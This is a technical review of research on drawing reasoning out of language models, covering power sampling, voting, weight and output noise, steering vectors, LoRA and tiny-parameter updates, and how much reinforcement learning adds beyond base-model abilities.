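
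The size of the gain also depends on the test set-up. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, almost twice Karan and Du's 32.9% and slightly above Karan and Du's result with power sampling. There, Karan and Du's method raised the score only to 76.2%, and lowering the temperature alone raised it to 72.0%.

### Faster samplers

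Metropolis–Hastings sampling spends much of its computation rewriting text the model was never uncertain about. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, give the example of a theorem that can be proved in two ways. The model chooses one early on and spends most of the text carrying it out, so a rewrite from a random position usually changes only details. Their sampler is more likely to restart where the entropy of the next token, a measure of the model's uncertainty, has just jumped. Restarting solutions from the positions with the largest jumps produced 63% distinct final answers, compared with 47% for the smallest jumps. Choosing restart positions by these jumps raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score from 67.4% to 71.9%.

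*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal to save time. Its program skips any block in which the model was nearly certain throughout, and ran up to 12.6 times faster than Karan and Du's method in the same software. Its scores were mostly similar or slightly better, but Guo and colleagues reported the best of four settings on each test, which favours their method.

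Azizi and colleagues replace the rewriting with a program that writes 64 answers at once and gives each a weight, the running product of its Z values. When a few answers hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops the others. At the end it draws one answer according to the weights. This takes 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis–Hastings. Working in parallel shortens the wait, but the model still has to write 64 answers.

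On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three newer methods score between 75.8% and 79.0%, close to Karan and Du's 74.8% and the RL version's 78.5%. All four samplers aim at roughly the same distribution, so better algorithms mainly reach it faster. They can't do much when the model's most likely answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested five models of up to 8 billion parameters on the 2026 AIME, and the highest score was 13.1%. On GPQA, their method raised Qwen2.5-7B only from 29.4% to 30.2%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

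Sharpening can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to reason at length, scored lower at low temperature than with ordinary sampling on grade-school mathematics (86.5% against 88.1%) and on programming (40.8% against 46.8%). Azizi and colleagues attribute this to sharpening cutting the reasoning short. Their method, which starts at α = 1 and raises it over the first 100 tokens, outperformed ordinary sampling in all four tests.

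### Voting on the final answer

Power sampling treats each text separately, although many different solutions can end in the same final answer. Majority voting counts such solutions together. It samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) introduced this method. In the two-token example, if "ba" and "bb" lead to the same answer, that answer has a total probability of 0.6 and usually wins the vote, while power sampling usually returns "ab".

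Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a guarantee for voting. If K independent samples choose among m possible answers, and the most probable answer leads the next by γ, the vote returns it with probability of at least

1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2)

If a model gives three different final answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, taking the most common answer from a thousand samples returns the first at least 98% of the time. If that answer is wrong, voting makes the mistake almost certain.

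Voting helps a great deal when the model is strong enough. Dufour and colleagues took a vote over 50 solutions per problem from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a version of Olmo trained to follow instructions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 63.3% with greedy decoding to 77.7%. Its score on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to make a target number, rose from 66.6% to 92.1%. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, voting lowered the score on short programming tasks from 27.0% to 11.8%. Voting also requires generating 50 answers per problem, and a program must be able to compare the final answers, so it doesn't suit tasks such as writing an essay.

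### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 5,000 variants of a trained model, each by adding a little random noise to every weight. They scored each variant on 200 training problems and had the best 50 vote on every test problem. The method uses no gradients, and no variant depends on any other.

The largest gain was on Countdown, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 10.8% to 63.6%. GRPO and PPO, another RL algorithm, left the model at about 10% with the same training computation. Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models have many "experts" at particular tasks nearby, packed densely enough that random guessing finds them.

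On grade-school mathematics, none of the random variants of a 0.5-billion-parameter model matched the original, but 64% of the variants of a 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat theirs. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Variants that did best on one task tended to do worse on others, as one would expect of specialists. Random changes to a network that had not been pretrained achieved almost nothing.

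Gan and Isola also examined how much of the improvement came from formatting. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, 19.0% of the test problems changed from wrong to right only because the answer now appeared in the required format. Another 12.3% had been wrong in substance and became right. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the gain.

In the comparison with RL, the variants also get 50 answers per problem, while the RL models get only one. On Countdown with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the RL models reached about 79% when they voted too, compared with 85% for the variants. The best single variant did much worse than 50 variants voting.

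### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced these gains and then tried to find out which parts of the method were necessary. Adding noise to just one layer recovered much of the improvement. They then left the weights alone and added the noise to the scores that the model gives each possible next token, just before choosing one:

scoreᵢ(v) = score(v) + σεᵢ(v)

Here εᵢ(v) is a random number for token v, and σ sets the size of the noise. Variant i uses the same random numbers for every token it writes and every problem it answers, and always picks the token with the highest score. It therefore has a fixed bias towards some tokens and against others. The noise does not change the computation inside the network. Selection and voting work as before.

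On MATH-500, output noise raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight changes when both methods chose from 1,000 variants. Weight changes nearly closed that gap with 5,000 variants, reaching 80.7%. When Dufour and colleagues reran the comparison with Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 variants each, the scores were 72.7% and 70.0%. The evidence suggests that the two methods perform equally well. Over 28 combinations of model and task, they were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each was better in three.

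A small change to the weights also has about the same effect as a shift in the output scores. A linear approximation of that shift correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which weight noise changed the model's top choice of token. But Dufour and colleagues measured this on fixed text, and small differences can grow as a model continues from its own output.

The dispute is largely about how well plain voting works. Gan and Isola reported that it raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's score on Countdown only from 64.8% to 66.8%. Dufour and colleagues, using the same model and task, got 92.0% from plain voting and 91.8% from voting with noise added to the weights. If their figure for plain voting is right, the noise did not improve the result there.

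That doesn't rule out experts near the pretrained weights. Dufour and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest density of improved variants at 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues also did not rerun Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the largest gain. In Gan and Isola's tests, that model reached only 25.6% on Countdown with plain voting, but 60.3% with a method that moves the weights step by step towards random changes that score well. Voting can't explain the second result, because that method gives one answer per problem. Better formatting might, since Gan and Isola measured how much formatting contributed only on grade-school mathematics.

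### What the 200 labelled problems contribute

Both methods use 200 problems with known answers to choose their variants. Choosing 50 variants out of 1,000 adds at most about 280 bits of information, which can't include answers to the test problems. The choice can favor habits that help throughout a task, such as a particular answer format.

Selecting the best variants adds very little when the model is strong. Among weight-noise variants of an Olmo model on Countdown, the best one gained 11 points on the 200 problems used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. Luck alone could give the best of 1,000 equally good variants a gain of about 11 points on the selection problems. On new problems, the selected variants averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen ones 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. The random variants' small lead over the original fits Gan and Isola's claim that many nearby models are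 slightly better, but it is much smaller than the gain from voting.

Selection matters more when a model's answers are unreliable. In the rerun with Gan and Isola's code, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 12.5% of Countdown problems with greedy decoding and 24.9% with plain voting. Selected weight variants reached 33.2%, and selected output biases reached 40.4%. Selection can work here because each variant keeps its bias from one problem to the next. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers every time, so a sample's success on one problem can't be used to select better samples on the next.

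Selection can also favor useless behavior. On a test of sorting chemical reactions into ten classes, the same model's score rose from 6.3% to 31.9% with either kind of noise. Always naming the most common class gives the same score, so the gain is not evidence of hidden chemical knowledge.

Gan and Isola also trained a single model to imitate the answers of the 50 voting variants. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on grade-school mathematics from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% the variants reached by voting. Dufour and colleagues got 79.2% from the same original model by plain voting over 50 answers. In this case, a short training run mostly reduced the computation needed to reach a score that the model could already reach with 50 attempts.

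## Small changes inside a frozen model

When random changes to a model's weights help, it is hard to tell what they did. Researchers can instead look for a specific change and apply it to a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. If a very small change makes the model reason better, the model presumably already had most of what it needed. The strength of that inference depends on how the researchers found the change and how much information the change could hold.

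### A direction that only the trained model uses

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to a layer's activations as the model runs. Researchers can make one by averaging the activations just before some behaviour and subtracting the average activations from elsewhere. In 2025, Ward, Lin and colleagues did this for backtracking, in which a model interrupts its solution with a word like "Wait" and reconsiders.

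The researchers marked the backtracking sentences in solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. They built the vector from the base model's layer 10 activations on the five-token span starting 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence. The vector therefore reflects something the base model represents shortly before the reasoning model backtracks.

They then added the vector to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. That model wrote "Wait" much more often, but the vector did not make the base model backtrack. A vector computed from the trained model's own activations pointed in a similar direction and also did not make the base model backtrack. The first vector did not directly raise the score of "Wait", and random noise of the same kind had only a slight effect.

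Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something useful and that further training led the model to use it. They tested whether the representation tracked uncertainty, but the results were unclear. Their conclusion partly supports both views, because the representation came from pretraining but the behaviour appeared only after further training.

Failing to make the base model backtrack is weak evidence that it can't, because vectors taken from activations often fail where trained ones succeed. Gröger and colleagues compared the two on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input. Trained vectors scored 0.68 on average for producing the behaviour, compared with 0.17 for the best of three methods that take vectors from activations. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*,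 Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) also argue that ordinary steering is too rigid and often degrades the text. They optimise the activations under a constraint that keeps the writing coherent, and report better results than existing steering methods.

### Steering a base model with a thinking model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained and used many vectors. They tried to rebuild the performance of a thinking model, their term for a model trained to write long reasoning, from its base model and a few added parts.

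They first sorted the sentences that thinking models write into categories. They collected solutions to 12,102 exam questions, split them into about 430,000 sentences, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each average from at most three features. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features, but the researchers tried only 5 to 50, so each feature had to cover a broad kind of sentence. Between 10 and 20 categories described the sentences reasonably well. A language model named the features from examples, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations". For one of the thinking models, a person independently labelled the 15 groups, and these labels matched the language model's fully on eight and partly on six.

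Next, they trained one vector per category. The base model read a thinking model's solution, and at each token where it would have written something else, training adjusted the vector for that category to make the thinking model's token more likely. A small network, trained at the same time, set how strongly to apply the vector.

In the resulting hybrid, the base model generates the text. The thinking model processes the same text, and the autoencoder uses the thinking model's activations to pick the category of the next step. The program then adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations. It does this at an average of 5% to 29% of tokens, depending on the pair of models.

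One MATH-500 problem is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, rejected it as too low, and tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17.

### Reinforcement learning against distillation

The researchers measure success by the share of the gap between the base model and the thinking model that the hybrid recovers:

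(hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (ICML 2026) covers nine pairs of base and thinking models. Four of the thinking models were trained with RL, four by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, with a mixture of RL and imitation. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the RL pairs but only 11% for the distilled pairs. The vectors also fitted the RL models' text far better. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation installs new ones.

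That would fit the backtracking result, since the model Ward and colleagues steered was also distilled. But the vectors are trained to reproduce a thinking model's exact words, so a poor fit may partly reflect R1's unfamiliar style rather than new skills. In the distilled 14-billion-parameter pair, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 went to restating the problem and 17% to remarks about the reasoning itself, so the hybrid barely used the vectors for calculation. The four RL models all come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the comparison is between two families of models as well as two kinds of training.

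In the first version of the work, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported recovering up to 91% of the gap and concluded more broadly that thinking models in general mostly learn when to use existing skills. These were the MATH-500 scores in that version, in percent.

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18 |
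| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

The 91% comes from QwQ-32B, which the first version classed as an RL model and the final version put in neither group. The four distilled pairs averaged about 35% here and 51% on GSM8K, well above the later 11%.

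The first version prompted the base model to reason step by step, while the final version gave it only the question, so that the prompt could not supply the reasoning. The first version also tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the token to which the thinking model gave the highest probability. In the final version, the trained network set the strength, and the vectors were trained on a different set of questions, mostly mathematics. The final version also added the four RL models. Because all of this changed at once, it isn't clear which changes lowered the distilled pairs' results.

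Small gaps make the measure unstable. In the first version, the hybrid recovered 82% of one gap on GSM8K, but this was only 1.8 points out of 2.2, or nine problems out of 500. Results also depend on the grading method. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When'*, reran the smallest pair, which had shown no gain in the original work. The hybrid scored 59.4% on GSM8K, 19 points below the base model, compared with a gap of 3 points in the original. Nasvytis graded with a program that extracts numbers instead of a language model, and changing the extraction method moved the base model's score by 12 points. For the final version, Venhoff and colleagues checked their language-model grader against a person and found close agreement.

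### What the thinking model contributes

The hybrid needs a finished thinking model at every step, so its results can't show that the base model would reason well alone. The thinking model has already learned to solve such problems, and its choices may carry some of that ability into the hybrid.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce correct answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the thinking model also supplies new information for each problem through the choice of where to steer and which vector to use. If a program steers 12% of the tokens in a 600-token answer, these choices can convey up to about 600 bits, and an answer to an AIME problem takes only 10. The choices may carry no information about the answer, but they have enough capacity to encode it. Well-placed choices can also have a large effect.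 *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports that about 8% of tokens account for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model.

An experiment in the first version helps separate the two contributions. Besides the category vectors, the hybrid used a general "bias" vector trained on whole solutions, which mostly captured style, such as fuller explanations. On MATH-500, this vector alone raised Qwen2.5-32B from 63.4% to 76.8%, about two-thirds of the full hybrid's gain. Adding category vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. The full hybrid, which added the right vectors at the right moments, reached 84.4%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on choosing categories, and the objection applies most strongly to the last seven points or so.

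The distilled pairs partly answer the objection. Their hybrids used a thinking model in the same way and recovered little, so access to a stronger model's choices is not enough. A cleaner test would replace the thinking model with a small controller that takes only the base model's activations as input.

### One constant shift for every input

If a single bias vector can have such a large effect, ordinary fine-tuning may also work mainly by adding something constant. Gröger and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method for fine-tuning a model with less compute.

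A layer multiplies its input activations z by a weight matrix W. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, W has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank. A reduces the activations to r quantities, and B turns each quantity into a direction to add to the output. At rank 8, the two matrices have about 65,000 entries. Because BA multiplies z, LoRA can change each input differently. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, that change splits exactly into two parts:

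BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

The term BAμ is constant across inputs, while the other term varies. Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models for 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then ran the models with only one of the two terms. With the constant term alone, the models kept 85% of the gain from training. With the varying term alone, they kept 61% to 84%, depending on how the constant term was removed. On these tests, the constant term was enough for most of the gain but often not necessary for it.

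They also trained the constant directly, as one vector per layer. These vectors gave a mean accuracy of 0.746 across the 17 tests, compared with 0.745 for the rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the model without adaptation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors have about 43,000 trained parameters, while the LoRA has 9.2 million.

These tests are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. Raising the LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its accuracy by only 0.003, so there was little for it to learn. LoRA also kept 83% of its gain when active only while the model read the question, and 12% when active only during the answer, whereas a model working through a long solution does much of its computation while writing. However, Gröger and colleagues cite Sinii and colleagues (2025), who used RL to train one vector per layer and matched fully trained reasoning models on mathematics tests.

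The constant part kept 74% of the gain, its lowest share, on the letter cipher described earlier and a lookup table of words, two tasks with arbitrary rules. It kept 92% on tasks such as copying the input, whose rule the model already knew. The elicitation view predicts a difference in this direction. But a constant vector trained directly on the cipher can store its key, so the vector's success doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

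Better evidence comes from Gröger and colleagues' tests of OLMo-2-7B at different stages of pretraining. They trained it to write in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA taught the model to produce 40 to 42 of the scripts, but with a constant vector it produced only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, it produced 38 to 41 with a constant vector. The vector had the same number of entries each time, so the difference must come from what the model learned between those stages.

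### Thirteen trained numbers

Other researchers cut the number of trained parameters until performance fell. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the result doesn't depend on finding especially influential ones.

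Small updates work better in larger models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on only 29 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such solutions. This complicates the claim that distillation teaches new skills. If 29 examples are enough for a large model, imitation may mostly bring out what it already knows, while a small model would have to learn more.

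The smallest update for reasoning comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Its method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix using that matrix's own strongest directions, mixed by fixed random matrices, and trains only how much of each mixture to add. With 13 trained numbers, about 15 of the 196 adapted matrices in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct share each number. The table gives percent accuracy after RL on mathematics problems.

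| Model | Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 76.0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
| | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 |
| | 252 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 13.3 | 45.0 |
| | all (3.1 billion) | 87.0 | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
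| | all (7.6 billion) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On the larger model, 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the average gain from training every weight, but on the smaller one, 16 parameters recovered less than a third.

The result that drew attention is a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with the larger model. In the table, however, the same model starts at 88.2%, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from another paper, so the gain is 15 points or less than four, depending on the set-up. The gains on harder tests are more impressive, though they also use starting scores taken from other work. The models were already instruction-tuned, so the 13 numbers came on top of a good deal of post-training.

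Imitation did much worse than RL at this size, scoring 83% on GSM8K against RL's 91% with 13 parameters, and 84% against 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that an example solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is right, and a model trained by imitation has to learn them all. RL trains the model only on whether each attempt was correct. If they are right, part of what a model learns from distillation may be its teacher's way of writing.

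Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Some of that knowledge may be memorised. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and they note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

### How much a small update can carry

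Freezing a model doesn't limit what researchers can add to it. In *INTACT*, Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) leave Llama-3.2-3B unchanged but train a separate network of 107 million parameters that reads the model's activations and inserts 16 vectors after each question. This raises the GSM8K score from 75.8% to 79.3%. Because the network computes new vectors for every question, the gain may come from the network's computation rather than from abilities Llama already had.

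Even a constant vector can hold a lot of information. The 43,000 numbers that shift Qwen2.5-1.5B hold up to 690,000 bits at 16 bits each, more than the 400,000-bit dictionary that clearly supplies a skill instead of exposing one. Thirteen numbers hold only 208 bits, about as much as a 12-token prompt.

The strongest objection to the 13-parameter result is that optimisation may find 208 bits that are far more effective than any 208 bits a person could write. An update that small can't contain a course in mathematics, but it could contain a short procedure that the model lacked. The key to a letter cipher takes only 88 bits, and a habit such as checking each step might take no more. Scores before training can't settle whether the model already had the procedure, because a model with an unused ability and a model without it may do equally badly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable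 Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits of task-relevant information training stores in the weights, and argues that teaching and eliciting need different amounts.

A practical way to check whether a small update relies on what a model has already learned is to give the same update to models that have learned different things, as Gröger and colleagues did with checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The comparison of model sizes is a weaker check, and it also suggests that the update relies on earlier learning. Training 13 parameters on successive checkpoints of one model would be a more direct test.

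Even if the ability was there all along, reaching it took 90,000 attempts by the full model, each marked against a known answer. To set the 13 numbers, Morris and colleagues made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass.

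## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning (RL) does to a model. Some think it only makes the model more likely to write correct solutions that it could already write occasionally. Others think it can also give the model abilities it lacked.

### One training step

Most of the studies use the GRPO algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage,

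Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. The training step adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

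If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens mostly on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will have at least one success in about 8% of its groups of eight. At once in 100,000 attempts, fewer than 0.01% of groups will contain a success.

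Reinforcement learning (RL) can only reinforce answers that the model writes. This is the main theoretical reason to think that RL exposes existing abilities rather than creating new ones. But every step changes the model slightly, and after thousands of steps it may write solutions that the original model would almost never have written.

### Base models with many attempts

The best-known evidence that RL adds little comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared base models with RL-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the RL models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of quantitative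 problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128.

Since pass@k also counts lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests, although the starting models there had already had some post-training. They conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation can teach it new ones.

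RL can make a model solve fewer problems when it is given many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains this as polarisation, in which training pushes the success rate towards certainty on some problems and towards zero on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL changes this to 90% on one and 0.1% on the other. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to about 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model solves both problems almost every time, but the RL model solves the second only 12% of the time, so its pass@128 is about 56%. A fall in pass@k at large k therefore shows that the losses outweighed the gains, but RL may still have taught the model something.

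In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual problems instead of averages. They found 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding before RL but correctly after it. When the base model attempted each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. The problems were not hard for it, since 23.5% of single attempts were correct and it solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts. RL therefore did not make these 29 problems solvable, because the base model could already solve them, but this test can't show what happens on problems that the base model never solves.

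Some of the gain from RL came from following the answer format rather than from better mathematics. Du and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct strictly, requiring the answer in a set format, and leniently, ignoring the format. A short RL run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, well within the margin of error. In another test, worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, far below the 61.4% it reached after RL.

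All these comparisons depend on the choice of test. In the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on generated word problems, RL raised pass@128 above the base model's level only if pretraining had lightly covered that kind of problem and the RL problems were slightly too hard for the model. School and competition mathematics are common in pretraining data, so a base model is most likely to catch up with an RL-trained one on those problems.

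### Random rewards and contaminated tests

If RL mostly exposes abilities the model already has, the rewards may not need to be very informative. In 2025, Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty marking in RL, training with these rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

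The Qwen model may have seen the test. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the text of 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Training on random rewards could then have strengthened memorised solutions. The survey also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the rise for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only a marginal one for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. It also reports that the base model's starting score was probably too low because of a mismatch in the set-up. The 21.4-point gain is close to the 19.4 points that Karan and Du gained on the same model and test by lowering the temperature, so random rewards may have done little more than make the model's output less varied.

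Contamination also weakens the comparisons at large k, because Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models for most of their mathematics tests. A base model that has memorised a solution can occasionally produce it without being able to reason its way to it. However, they also tested Llama-3.1-8B, and its base model overtook the RL version too.

Researchers disagree about whether random rewards help, and whether contamination is the reason when they do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. Another proposed explanation for the gains is that clipping, a limit on how far one training step can move a probability, favours whatever the model already tends to write. A third is that accurate models write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the training harms them less.

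Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations with newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have been in the training data. They compared OLMo-2-7B at the end of ordinary pretraining with the same model after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained each version 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When trained on answers written by the mid-trained version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the mid-trained one 13.7. On answers written by the earlier version, they gained 0.6 and 4.5 points. Since both versions trained on the same answers, answer quality can't explain the difference between them.

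In the study's most striking result, a mid-trained model went from 13.5% to 80.0% after training on random rewards. But this was the best of 16 runs whose average gain was 4.5 points, and identifying it required knowing the right answers. Choosing one run in 16 adds too little information to teach the model arithmetic. The result resembles the gains from adding random noise to a model's weights.

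The prompt also had to specify the kind of task. Mao and colleagues trained a slightly later version of the model on prompts with random tokens in place of questions. When the prompts still included the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

They applied the same method to versions saved throughout training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked, but random ones produced large gains only once mid-training began. Two versions that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a model's score before reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how much it will learn. Random rewards seem to work only when earlier training data has prepared the model to reason, which supports the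 view that they expose an existing ability. These results, like the experiments with opening words, also suggest that much of this ability comes from mid-training.

### Which tokens carry the gain

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated where in an answer the improvement from RL arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RL raised the share of correct answers from 10.00% to 19.32%. The RL model's answers were about twice as long, at 6,504 tokens, and contained "Wait" 5.7 times on average, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Nearly all of the RL model's answers began "Alright, I have this problem".

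They then changed how the base model generated its answers, to see which difference mattered. Power sampling, which favours answers that the model finds likely as a whole, scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025. Greedy decoding scored 16.7% and 13.3%, so the extra computation didn't help overall. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which was 18% to 27% of what RL added. The power-sampled answers on AIME were also more likely to end in repetition or without a final answer. Karan and Du had used power sampling to come within four points of RL on MATH-500 with older Qwen models, but their result doesn't seem to extend to stronger RL models or harder problems.

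The most informative method runs the base model and the RL model at every token. It samples from the base model when both rank the same next token as most likely, and otherwise uses the RL model's top choice. The models' top choices differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer.

| What generates the answer | Correct answers (%) | Share of RL gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
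| Base model | 10.00 | 0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35 |
| The same, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.74 | 51 |
| Base model, with the RL model's token at disagreements | 18.44 | 90.5 |
| RL model | 19.32 | 100 |

The recovery in the fourth row is (18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00), or about 91%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

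A single opening word accounts for about a third of the gain, and the tokens that the RL model supplied after it added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect from a similar opening in Qwen3-14B, where it matched RL on AIME 2024. Their model was larger and their RL run was short, and either could explain the difference.

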